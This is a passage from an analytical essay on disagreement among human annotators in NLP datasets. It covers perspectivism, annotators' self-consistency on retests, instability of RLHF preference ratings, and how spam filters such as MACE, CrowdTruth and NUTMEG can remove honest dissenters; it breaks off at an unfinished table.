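Accuracy against the majority label cannot distinguish the models. Cross-entropy gives the overconfident model a worse score, but only scoring predictions of each annotator's label gives a better one to the model that has learned who disagrees. Which model is better depends on whether the developer wants a single verdict, an estimate of public opinion or a prediction for a particular user.

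Fleisig and colleagues argue that a problem remains when a system must give one output, because the field can measure that output's quality only by its similarity to the aggregated label. Scoring the output against every annotator's label and averaging, as Resnick and colleagues suggest, only partly helps, because the majority's answer still scores best on any one item unless the developer gives some annotators more weight than others. Choosing those weights is as much a moral decision as a technical one.

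Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, propose a broader standard with seven parts. A model should recognize when an input calls for more than one answer, what kind of subjectivity is involved and why it arises. It should predict the range of judgements accurately, match how common each one is, and include minority views. It should also express all this without overwhelming the user. They admit that the last two aims can conflict, since a complete list of perspectives may be too long to be useful. The standard also assumes that minority views ought to appear, so someone who doubts that will not accept a high score as evidence.

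### Preserving disagreement as an end in itself

Plank's case for embracing human label variation is partly moral. Plank argues that human labels carry people's interpretations and values, and that technology made for people needs them to be inclusive. Cabitza and colleagues formally set out the broader position, known as perspectivism, in 2023. According to Xu and Jurgens, Cabitza and colleagues advocate models that integrate diverse viewpoints instead of collapsing them into one standard. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a weak form of perspectivism, in which developers consider several perspectives only while collecting labels, from a strong form, in which the model's output reflects them too.

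Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. In their history of language technology, developers first treated variation as noise to discard and later as a signal that could improve performance. Xu and colleagues think the second attitude is also inadequate, now that language models advise the public and can influence political beliefs. They want pluralism to be a guiding principle of design, even at additional cost. Their reasoning can be reconstructed in four steps:

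1. Differences that remain after careful judgement express people's values.
2. Developers whose systems influence many people should take those people's values into account.
3. Aggregation removes minority values from what the system learns.
4. Therefore developers should preserve the differences, whether or not this improves measured performance.

The argument is a strong objection to dropping minority views as soon as they stop raising a benchmark score. But it does not quite show that variation is an end in itself, because its second step is about what developers owe people. If everyone came to agree after a fair discussion, there would be less variation, but it is hard to see who would have been wronged. Giving people a hearing seems to be what matters for its own sake, and preserving their labels is one way to do that.

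### Whose views, which views and who decides

Keeping every label records only the views of the people who did the labelling. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work site, are younger and whiter than the country, and that a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset. Small panels make this worse. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 13% of participants were Black. A panel of five drawn at random from such a pool would have no Black member about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). If that panel labelled a post attacking Black people, the labels would record disagreement only among people the post does not attack.

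Xu and colleagues accept the point and recommend borrowing from survey research by defining the population, recruiting by quota and reweighting the answers afterwards. Recruitment matters most, because reweighting cannot supply the views of a group with no members on the panel. Sap and colleagues' second study addressed this by having every post rated by two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals. However, Röttger and colleagues think a representative spread of beliefs about each item would take dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. Fleisig and colleagues add that repeated requests for minority opinions can burden the people asked, especially if they get no better service in return.

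Even a perfectly representative panel would not settle whether a common view is acceptable. The annotators in Sap and colleagues' study who scored high on racist beliefs may well have read the posts carefully and answered honestly. If so, their labels count as human label variation, and a strong perspectivist seems committed to a model that gives weight to their judgement that prejudiced posts are harmless. Sap and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they urge developers to shift power towards the targets of oppression.

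Aggregation does not solve this problem. Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. An annotator whose label is far from the average is statistically biased, but the average itself may be prejudiced, so the popularity or rarity of a view cannot settle whether it is acceptable.

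A perspectivist can reply that recording a view does not mean endorsing it, and that a developer cannot examine or exclude a view that nobody recorded. This is a good defence of weak perspectivism, but it does not justify repeating every recorded view in a model's answers. To decide which views the model should repeat, a developer needs some account of which ones are reasonable.

Some decisions still allow only one outcome. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissents alongside it. They suggest that an AI system could likewise preserve disagreement in its reasoning while giving a single decision. The comparison is helpful, but a label of "not offensive" lacks the reasons that a judge's dissent offers to later courts. Plank recommends asking annotators for written explanations, which would make their labels more like dissents.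 The decision would still go against some annotators, and somebody would still have to choose the voting rule.

### Letting the purpose decide

Röttger and colleagues argue that whether annotators' subjectivity is good or bad depends on what the dataset is for. They call surveying annotators' own beliefs descriptive annotation, and having annotators apply one written rule prescriptive annotation. Khurana and colleagues give the post "I hate boomers" as an example of a clear statement that people may judge differently. Suppose four of ten annotators answer "yes" and six answer "no".

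| | Descriptive annotation | Prescriptive annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Does this post meet the written criteria for hate speech? |
| Meaning of the 4–6 split | If everyone judged carefully, four of the ten find it hateful | The criteria are unclear, or some annotators misapplied them |
| Developer's next step | Keep all ten labels | Clarify the criteria or correct the errors |
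| Final label | 0.4 hateful, 0.6 not hateful | Hate speech or not, depending on the criteria |

Under the prescriptive approach, the short definition in Röttger and colleagues' experiment would not settle whether the post is hate speech. It required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members, and its only example of such a group was women. Annotators would have to decide for themselves whether "I hate" is abuse and whether a generation counts as protected. This may help explain why the short definition produced so little agreement. Under a longer guideline that treats declarations of hatred as abuse, the post is hate speech if age is listed as a protected characteristic and is not if age is omitted.

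An annotator who takes the post as a joke could therefore answer "no" to the descriptive question and "yes" to the prescriptive one without contradiction. A "no" would be a sincere opinion in a descriptive dataset but an error in a prescriptive one. When a developer leaves the question vague, nobody can tell afterwards whether a "no" was an opinion or an error. Röttger and colleagues found this problem in some abuse datasets, including one whose detailed criteria asked annotators whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag.

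Outsiders can read a written rule and object to it. But someone has to choose the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may ignore minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in it. High agreement can also hide a bad rule. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers who wanted consistent labels for violence on television ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty similarly criticize guidelines that force annotators to make choices they may not believe are valid.

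### From kinds of task to kinds of item

Some recent proposals try to say in advance where disagreement deserves attention. Kraus and Kroll adopt a scale with three levels:

- **Manifest content** is visible on the surface, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement here is probably error.
- **Latent pattern content** allows clear guidelines but leaves some reasonable doubt, such as what an ambiguous photograph shows.
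- **Latent projective content** requires annotators to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they identify sexist or political language. Kraus and Kroll would preserve disagreement at this level, while still taking care to reduce mistakes caused by tiredness or unclear instructions.

The scale is a sensible guide to designing a task, but items within one task can differ just as much. Kraus and Kroll give the example of a classifier that separates factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. They expect annotators to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence calling religions from India the most peaceful is evaluative. They expect disagreement about a sentence that laments the misery in some men's eyes and adds "Bless them!". The sentence about peaceful religions expresses the most contestable opinion of the three, yet it is easy to label,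 so the subjectivity of a text doesn't determine the subjectivity of its label.

Khurana and colleagues classify individual items on two dimensions. An item is ambiguous if a reader lacks information needed to interpret it, and polyphonic if people who interpret it the same way can still validly judge it differently. A threat to "take this bitch out" is ambiguous because the speaker may mean a woman or a dog. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic. "Wow, they are such a great community" may be both, since a reader must decide whether it is sarcastic and, if so, how serious the insult is. An open call to exclude a group from society, expressed with a slur, is neither.

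Both kinds of item could split annotators 60–40 and receive the same soft label, but they call for different responses. For the ambiguous one, a model should set out the possible meanings or ask who is speaking about whom. For "I hate boomers", more information about the sentence will not help, so the model should explain what people disagree about. The two kinds will not always be easy to tell apart. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters disagreed more when they saw a whole paragraph, so people may still disagree about an item that seems to lack context even after they are given it.

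## Whether a recorded judgement is a stable view

The case for keeping disagreement assumes that annotators would give the same labels again. If someone who called the Black Lives Matter tweet offensive would have called it harmless a week later, keeping that label would preserve a passing reaction, and a model that learned to predict this annotator's labels would learn a view the annotator does not consistently hold. Sap and colleagues' correlations between ratings and beliefs show that some differences between people are stable. But the researchers averaged ratings over several posts, so their results don't show how reliable a single label is.

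Disagreement can come from the item, the annotator or the design of the task. Xu and Jurgens list missing context, ambiguous wording and questions with no single answer as sources in the item. For annotators, they cite evidence that agreeable people rate more leniently and that community members label gang-related language differently from academics. Those differences should reappear if the same people repeat the work, but differences caused by slips or tiredness should not. In task design, fine-grained scales produce more disagreement than yes-or-no questions, and the order of the items can shift people's answers.

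### The parts of a rating

One can write a rating as a sum of these influences:

yᵢⱼₜ = m + aⱼ + bᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

Here yᵢⱼₜ is the rating that annotator i gives item j on occasion t, and m is the average of all ratings. The item part aⱼ is how much more offensive than average people in general find the comment. The annotator part bᵢ is how strict this person is across all comments. The annotator-by-item part vᵢⱼ is this person's particular reaction to this comment, for example because they object to friendly swearing. The momentary part eᵢⱼₜ covers whatever would be different on another day. (This simplifies the model of Chew and colleagues, who also separate what an item means from how hard it is to judge.)

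Suppose annotators A and B each rate two comments for offensiveness from 0 to 100, and the overall average is 50. Comment 1's ratings average 10 points above that, and A's ratings average 5 points above it. We would then expect A to rate comment 1 at 50 + 10 + 5 = 65, but A gave it 75. The extra 10 points could reflect a settled view or a passing mood.

| | First rating | Leftover | Average of later ratings if the leftover is a settled view | Average of later ratings if it was momentary |
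|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, comment 1 | 75 | +10 | 75 | 65 |
| A, comment 2 | 35 | −10 | 35 | 45 |
| B, comment 1 | 45 | −10 | 45 | 55 |
| B, comment 2 | 45 | +10 | 45 | 35 |

The first ratings fit both explanations equally well, and the only way to tell which is right is to ask A and B to rate the comments again. Hiring more annotators would not help, because each new person would also rate each comment only once. Repeating the ratings is an imperfect test, because annotators who remember their first answer may repeat a slip, and those who have changed their minds will look careless.

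### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers seldom ask the same annotator to rate an item more than once. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. In many of those, annotators rated the repeated items within a single session, so they may have remembered their earlier answers.

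For their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items that had already divided annotators. American crowd workers labelled them twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 who began, 16 completed everything.

| Task | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 |
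| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 |
| Does the phrase refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 |

People contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, and the gap column suggests how much of the disagreement between people this inconsistency could explain. If every annotator had the same 60% chance of calling a comment offensive each time they saw it, two people would disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and one person answering twice would contradict themselves just as often. Disagreement between people would exceed self-contradiction only if there were stable differences between them. By this estimate, stable differences account for about a fifth of the disagreement over offensive tweets and a third of the disagreement over whether one sentence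 follows from another.

These fractions are rough, since they come from 16 people and from items the researchers picked for being divisive. They still make it hard to treat each label as a settled view, but they don't make the splits meaningless. If each person would choose a label 60% of the time, a soft label of 0.6 describes them correctly, but there is no group of dissenters for a model to identify.

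Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to classify individual items. An item would be subjective if people disagreed with one another but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they did both. Only 14.5% of the items fell into the subjective group, compared with 36.5% in the ambiguous or difficult group. To check the scheme, two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures, and the researchers agreed little with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Even trained readers may therefore be unable to sort items reliably into ambiguous and polyphonic ones, as Khurana and colleagues propose.

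Preferences between chatbot answers may be no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They kept their preference in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called one answer only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). By comparison, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, though that study used different answers.

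Some judgements are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.37. If disagreement is signal, annotators should differ from one another but stay close to their own earlier answers, as they did here. But one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and someone wavering between 3 and 4 would always stay within it.

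People who know a task well can also contradict themselves. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert, who had written the labelling scheme, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The kappa between repetitions was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same sequence of functions but started it one segment earlier or later. One person's readings of three myths cannot establish how people in general behave, but they show that labels can change even when the reading behind them is fairly stable.

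The sentence-pair data that Chew and colleagues analysed include a different kind of retest. The four annotators also explained their labels, and two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Using a model, Chew and colleagues estimate that a typical annotator had about a 7% chance of rejecting their own earlier label and explanation. That is far below a quarter, but accepting an argument on rereading it is easier than reaching the same answer again from scratch. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, yet annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on those items. This is the best evidence among these studies that people stand by their dissent, but it is partly circular because the researchers used the pattern of annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

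### Answers without an opinion behind them

If people contradict themselves this often, some of them may have had no opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of instruction tuning that uses human preferences, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no attitude to measure. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference while answering. For example, they choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than about a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

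Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a task that demands an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
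| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or scale, or careless reading | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | Train on it and represent differences between people |

A constructed preference is hard to classify as noise or signal. It is not label noise if the annotator read carefully each time, but it is not a settled difference between people either. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can carry information. Someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on that. They object when the choice depends on features that a model should not learn, such as which answer came first.

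Asking annotators the same question repeatedly will not show whether they interpret it the same way. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, but they disagree about the meaning of the word, so the developer should clarify the question before treating their disagreement as a difference in values.

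### One greeting, three scores

To find such responses in real data, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of near-duplicate exchanges scored by the same annotator, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then kept only the pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. This left 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers read these pairs to classify them.

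| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

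It is hard to imagine a view of chatbots that would justify all three scores for the greeting. But there were only 44 cases, all selected for being inconsistent, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' ratings in general. The classification also depended on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. But PRISM's scores come from whole conversations, so an annotator might reasonably welcome a greeting at the start of a chat and find the same one irritating later.

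The 20% figure is less reliable than the 44 cases. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies, and scoring different replies differently is not a contradiction. In an appendix, 55% of a much larger pool of pairs at the same similarity threshold are inconsistent, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs count as the same question. It also depends on the cut-off, which Ghafouri and colleagues set at 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If those shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them would exceed a cut-off set this way. Stricter cut-offs lower the rate of inconsistency but do not bring it to zero.

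### The same request in other words

PluriHarms, the second dataset, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and judged that three of them made the same request in different words. Across 281 comparisons on those pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

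In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. Annotators rated the other prompt as worse by more than 15 points in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large gaps between equivalent prompts as constructed preferences, and these reversals as non-attitudes.

A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent. On average, annotators rated one version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other. That version mentions ignoring alarms, whereas the other mentions maximizing power output, so many annotators may have noticed a real difference. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. Its two versions had almost equal average ratings, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, so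 large differences in both directions must have cancelled out.

Even that pair does not show that the swings were momentary, because each annotator rated each wording only once. Someone who would always find one version more alarming looks just as inconsistent as someone answering at random. As with the first ratings of A and B, we cannot separate the annotator-by-item part from the momentary part.

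### Dropping half the annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most practical claim is that inconsistency changes a dataset's verdicts. To measure it across PluriHarms, they used language models to sort the prompts into themes of harm, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

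A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme vary about as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. Annotators below the median ratio, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other annotators did. The researchers then simulated panels of five and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half, rather than from all annotators, changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

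This ratio does not measure whether annotators would give the same prompt the same rating twice. An annotator who gives 95 to every prompt about cruelty to animals has no variance within that theme. Another who gives 20 to a mild prompt and 95 to a graphic one has high variance, even if both annotators would give the same ratings next month. The filter may therefore have removed people who distinguish between degrees of harm and kept people who condemn a whole topic, which could also explain why the remaining annotators were stricter.

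In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. Some verdicts change whichever half votes, so a fairer test would compare the filter with dropping a random half. The result still shows that a quality filter can change which moral outlook a dataset represents, a serious problem for developers who want to remove spam without removing dissent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

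### Could it all be noise or inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that a richer noise model could account for the inconsistencies, for instance by estimating separate parameters for each annotator and item. They argue that such a model would place all the types of response on a single scale of noise, when different types need different treatment. In their view, a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite the question that produced a constructed preference. They add that the inconsistencies are skewed towards permissive judgements, which standard noise models handle poorly.

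The second reply is weak because it relies on the inconsistency ratio, and Dawid and Skene's model can already represent an annotator who under-reports harm. The first reply is stronger, and the decomposition of a rating supports it. With only one rating per person per item, adding parameters cannot show whether a surprising rating reflected the annotator's view or a lapse.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. Demographics, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency ratios among 97 annotators. The ratio varied more between themes than between annotators, which counts against attributing the inconsistencies to a few unreliable annotators.

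Still, passing a check on one item does not prove that an annotator read the next one, and an annotator with no preference about a greeting has little reason to read it closely. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 could reflect either a non-attitude or a lapse in attention. The distinction hardly matters for a greeting, since neither gives a reward model anything useful to learn. It matters more for a contested question about harm, where a careful annotator may be torn.

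Another objection is cost, which Ghafouri and colleagues answer well. Suppose five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items. That many repeats would expose serious problems but could not rank ordinary annotators, because with 20 repeats, someone whose true rate of self-agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere between 55% and 95%.

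### The same annotators, a different question

A label may also change because the question is asked differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used 720 conversations from a preference dataset by the AI company Anthropic, each with two possible chatbot answers. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and had two of them label each conversation in two formats, at different times. In one format, annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they either chose the better answer and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither.

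Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the pairwise choices. This experiment does not support the belief that pairwise comparisons are more reliable, a belief that often leads developers to prefer them.

The two formats produced disagreement about largely different conversations. The correlation between the sizes of disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev also listed the ambiguous items in each format, meaning those on which the two annotators were at least three points apart. The overlap between the lists was 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. Unrelated lists of about the same sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11 to 0.15.

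Part of the explanation is that a person's general strictness affects every rating they give but cancels out when they compare two answers. Suppose one annotator gives two answers 5 and 4, and a stricter annotator gives them 2 and 1. They are three points apart on both answers, so the conversation looks ambiguous in the rating format, but both slightly prefer the first answer. Annotators can also give closer ratings and prefer different answers. If one gives 4 and 2 and the other gives 3 and 4, their ratings are at most two points apart, but one finds the first answer much better and the other finds the second slightly better.

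Strictness cannot explain everything, because annotators also contradicted their own preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev used each person's ratings to infer which answer that person preferred. The inferred preference matched the same person's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a third option. Two different people making direct choices agreed 59% of the time. On this measure, one person's answers differed between the two formats about as much as direct choices differed between two people.

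With only two annotators per conversation, these measurements are noisy. Even if people are evenly split between two answers, two annotators will agree half the time, and the conversation will look uncontroversial. Larger panels would probably have produced a higher correlation between the formats. But the same two people answered both times, so any stable disagreement between them about which answer was better should have tended to show up both times.

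Calling an item "ambiguous" is therefore incomplete without saying what question was asked and who answered it. Developers who delete ambiguous items would have removed mostly different conversations under each format, even though deletion raised the weighted kappa to about 0.7 in both, an apparent improvement in quality. The 3–2 split over the Black Lives Matter tweet likewise came from asking five people one question once. If the same five had rated the tweet from 1 to 5, or said which of two tweets was more offensive, the two dissenters might have been different people.

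## Removing bad labels without removing dissent

Most subjective datasets probably contain answers from people who weren't trying, as well as from people who tried and disagreed. To remove the first kind, developers often score each annotator's reliability and drop the lowest scorers. This filter can mistakenly keep spammers, who answer without doing the task, or remove dissenters, who do the task carefully and reach unusual answers. Keeping a spammer leaves noise in every item they labelled. Removing a dissenter loses a view, and nothing in the finished dataset shows that it is missing.

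### Filters tested on known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured how well common filters remove bad labels while keeping dissent. They needed datasets that still included spammers' answers and identified the spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered qualified.

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether a chatbot conversation is safe | Give opinions about crowd work |
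| Items | 350 conversations, 3-point scale | 16 questions, 7-point scale |
| Annotators, all of whom answered every item | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

The researchers scored annotators in four ways: MACE's trustworthiness estimate, CrowdTruth's worker score, average kappa with every other annotator, and a random score. They then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers.

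Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) designed the scores in *CrowdTruth 2.0* for tasks where some disagreement is legitimate. A worker's quality score is their average agreement with other individual workers, multiplied by their average agreement with everyone else's combined answers. Both averages give more weight to clear items, meaning those that good workers agree on. Because the scores depend on each other, they all start at 1 and are recalculated until they settle. A worker's score therefore falls little when they disagree about an ambiguous item, and most when they are the only one to disagree about an otherwise clear item.

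Fleisig and colleagues counted a filter's decision as correct if it removed a spammer or kept anyone else. By that measure, keeping everyone is correct for 85% of DICES annotators and 81% of survey workers. A filter does better only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, no method did better at any cut-off, so at least half of the people each one removed were not known spammers. On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than keeping everyone when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%, or about three to five people. CrowdTruth and random removal soon did worse than keeping everyone.

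Filtering also shifted the labels. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average label after filtering with the average among annotators who were not known spammers. On the survey, the gap changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of annotators, then grew. On DICES, it grew much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of labels most. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. Even a perfect filter that removed 5% would miss most of the spammers, catching only 6 of the 19 in DICES and 10 of the 40 in the survey.

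Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out, most visibly in DICES, gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers had unusually low entropy. Many filters are designed to catch annotators who answer more randomly than honest ones, but these spammers answered less randomly.

This finding partly reflects the screening criteria. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, flagged raters for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, so someone who clicked at random but slowly could have passed as honest. Still, repetitive spammers exist, and a filter should be able to find them.

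### The constant "no" and the honest dissenter

Suppose annotators label 100 comments, and nearly all of them agree that 30 are offensive and 70 are not. Four people differ from this consensus:

| Annotator | "Offensive" labels | Raw agreement with the others | Kappa with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no, not offensive" | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | about 50 | about 50% | about 0 |
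| Also objects to friendly swearing (35 comments) | 65 | 65% | 0.38 |
| Objects to friendly swearing (30 comments) but not to political insults in clean language (20 comments) | 40 | 50% | −0.09 |

A filter based on raw agreement would remove both dissenters before the person who always answers "no". CrowdTruth would do the same, because with one answer per comment its worker score is roughly the square of raw agreement. The constant answerer scores 0.49, and the dissenters score 0.42 and 0.25. Kappa is better. The constant answerer scores zero, because that person agrees with others exactly as often as chance predicts, and the first dissenter scores higher. But the second dissenter scores below zero, so on all three measures, any cut-off that removes the constant answerer also removes the second dissenter. The scores measure only how closely someone's answers match other people's, not whether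 that person read the comments.

Fleisig and colleagues found much the same when they simulated spammers. If the spammers clicked at random, all three methods beat keeping everyone. If they always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. (Kappa's failure is a little surprising, since an honest annotator should usually score above zero. One possible reason is that kappa between two constant answerers is 0/0, so the result depends on how the software handles it.)

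MACE found every annotator in DICES who always gave the same answer, because it estimates each annotator's spamming habit, which can include always clicking "no". It failed on the survey because most questions there shared the same most common answer, so someone who always gave that answer matched MACE's estimate of the truth almost every time.

### Asking annotators to stand by their reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, look for errors in individual labels instead of bad annotators. Theirs is the sentence-pair dataset that Chew and colleagues later analysed. The procedure has three steps:

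1. Four trained annotators labelled each of the 500 pairs "implies", "contradicts" or "neither". They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 explained labels.
2. At least a month later, they judged whether each unsigned explanation, including their own, made sense for its label.
3. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

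In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum. Another chose "contradicts" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but rejected their own explanation on review, even though two colleagues accepted it. All four rejected the only explanation for "implies", so "neither" was the only label left.

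Annotators did not reaffirm 11% of their explanations, which eliminated 129 of the 878 distinct labels. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and pairs still had 1.5 labels on average, so the procedure removed some disagreement without forcing a consensus. A lone dissenter's label is kept if the dissenter reaffirms it. If a majority of the other annotators decides instead, alpha reaches 0.69, but they can again outvote a dissenter.

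Under this procedure, an annotator who reads three colleagues' explanations may defer to them, and one who has misunderstood the task will approve the same mistake twice. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the procedure only on sentence pairs. It may be less useful for labeling offensiveness, where an explanation such as "this would hurt me" is hard to fault.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) offers some evidence that self-review removes too much. The study trained models on the labels from before and after the review, then compared their predictions on other pairs with the answers of 100 crowd workers per pair. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the predictions and the crowd's answers rose from 0.17 to 0.25 when the withdrawn labels were removed. Annotators may have withdrawn readings that many people share. But the training targets weighted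 the remaining labels equally, so removing one of two labels changed the target from 50–50 to 100% for the other. That could have caused much of the increase even if every withdrawn label was a mistake.

Zuo and colleagues also had language models decide which of the original labels to remove. This improved weighted F1, a score for choosing the right label, in all 24 combinations of models and settings. In 23 of them, it also moved predictions further from the crowd's distribution, which a developer who checked only weighted F1 would miss.

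### Judging competence within groups

Few datasets come with explanations, and annotators often can't be called back. NUTMEG, the model by Ivey and colleagues, works on existing labels if the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. It changes MACE's formula only by letting the correct label for an item differ between groups, so an annotator who is not spamming gives their own group's label. If people who object to friendly swearing form one group, they agree with one another, so NUTMEG can rate them as competent and keep a separate label for them. It would still give a low rating to someone in that group who clicked at random.

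In the simulations described earlier, NUTMEG recovered most of the smaller group's labels, and its accuracy on them fell by only about four points as spam rose from 0% to 25%. However, the simulated spammers answered at random, the kind of spam existing filters already handle. The simulations did not include people who always give the same answer.

Ivey and colleagues also varied the size of the smaller group. With 10% spam and the two groups disagreeing on 20% of items, NUTMEG's accuracy on the smaller group's labels was:

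| Labels per item | Group is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
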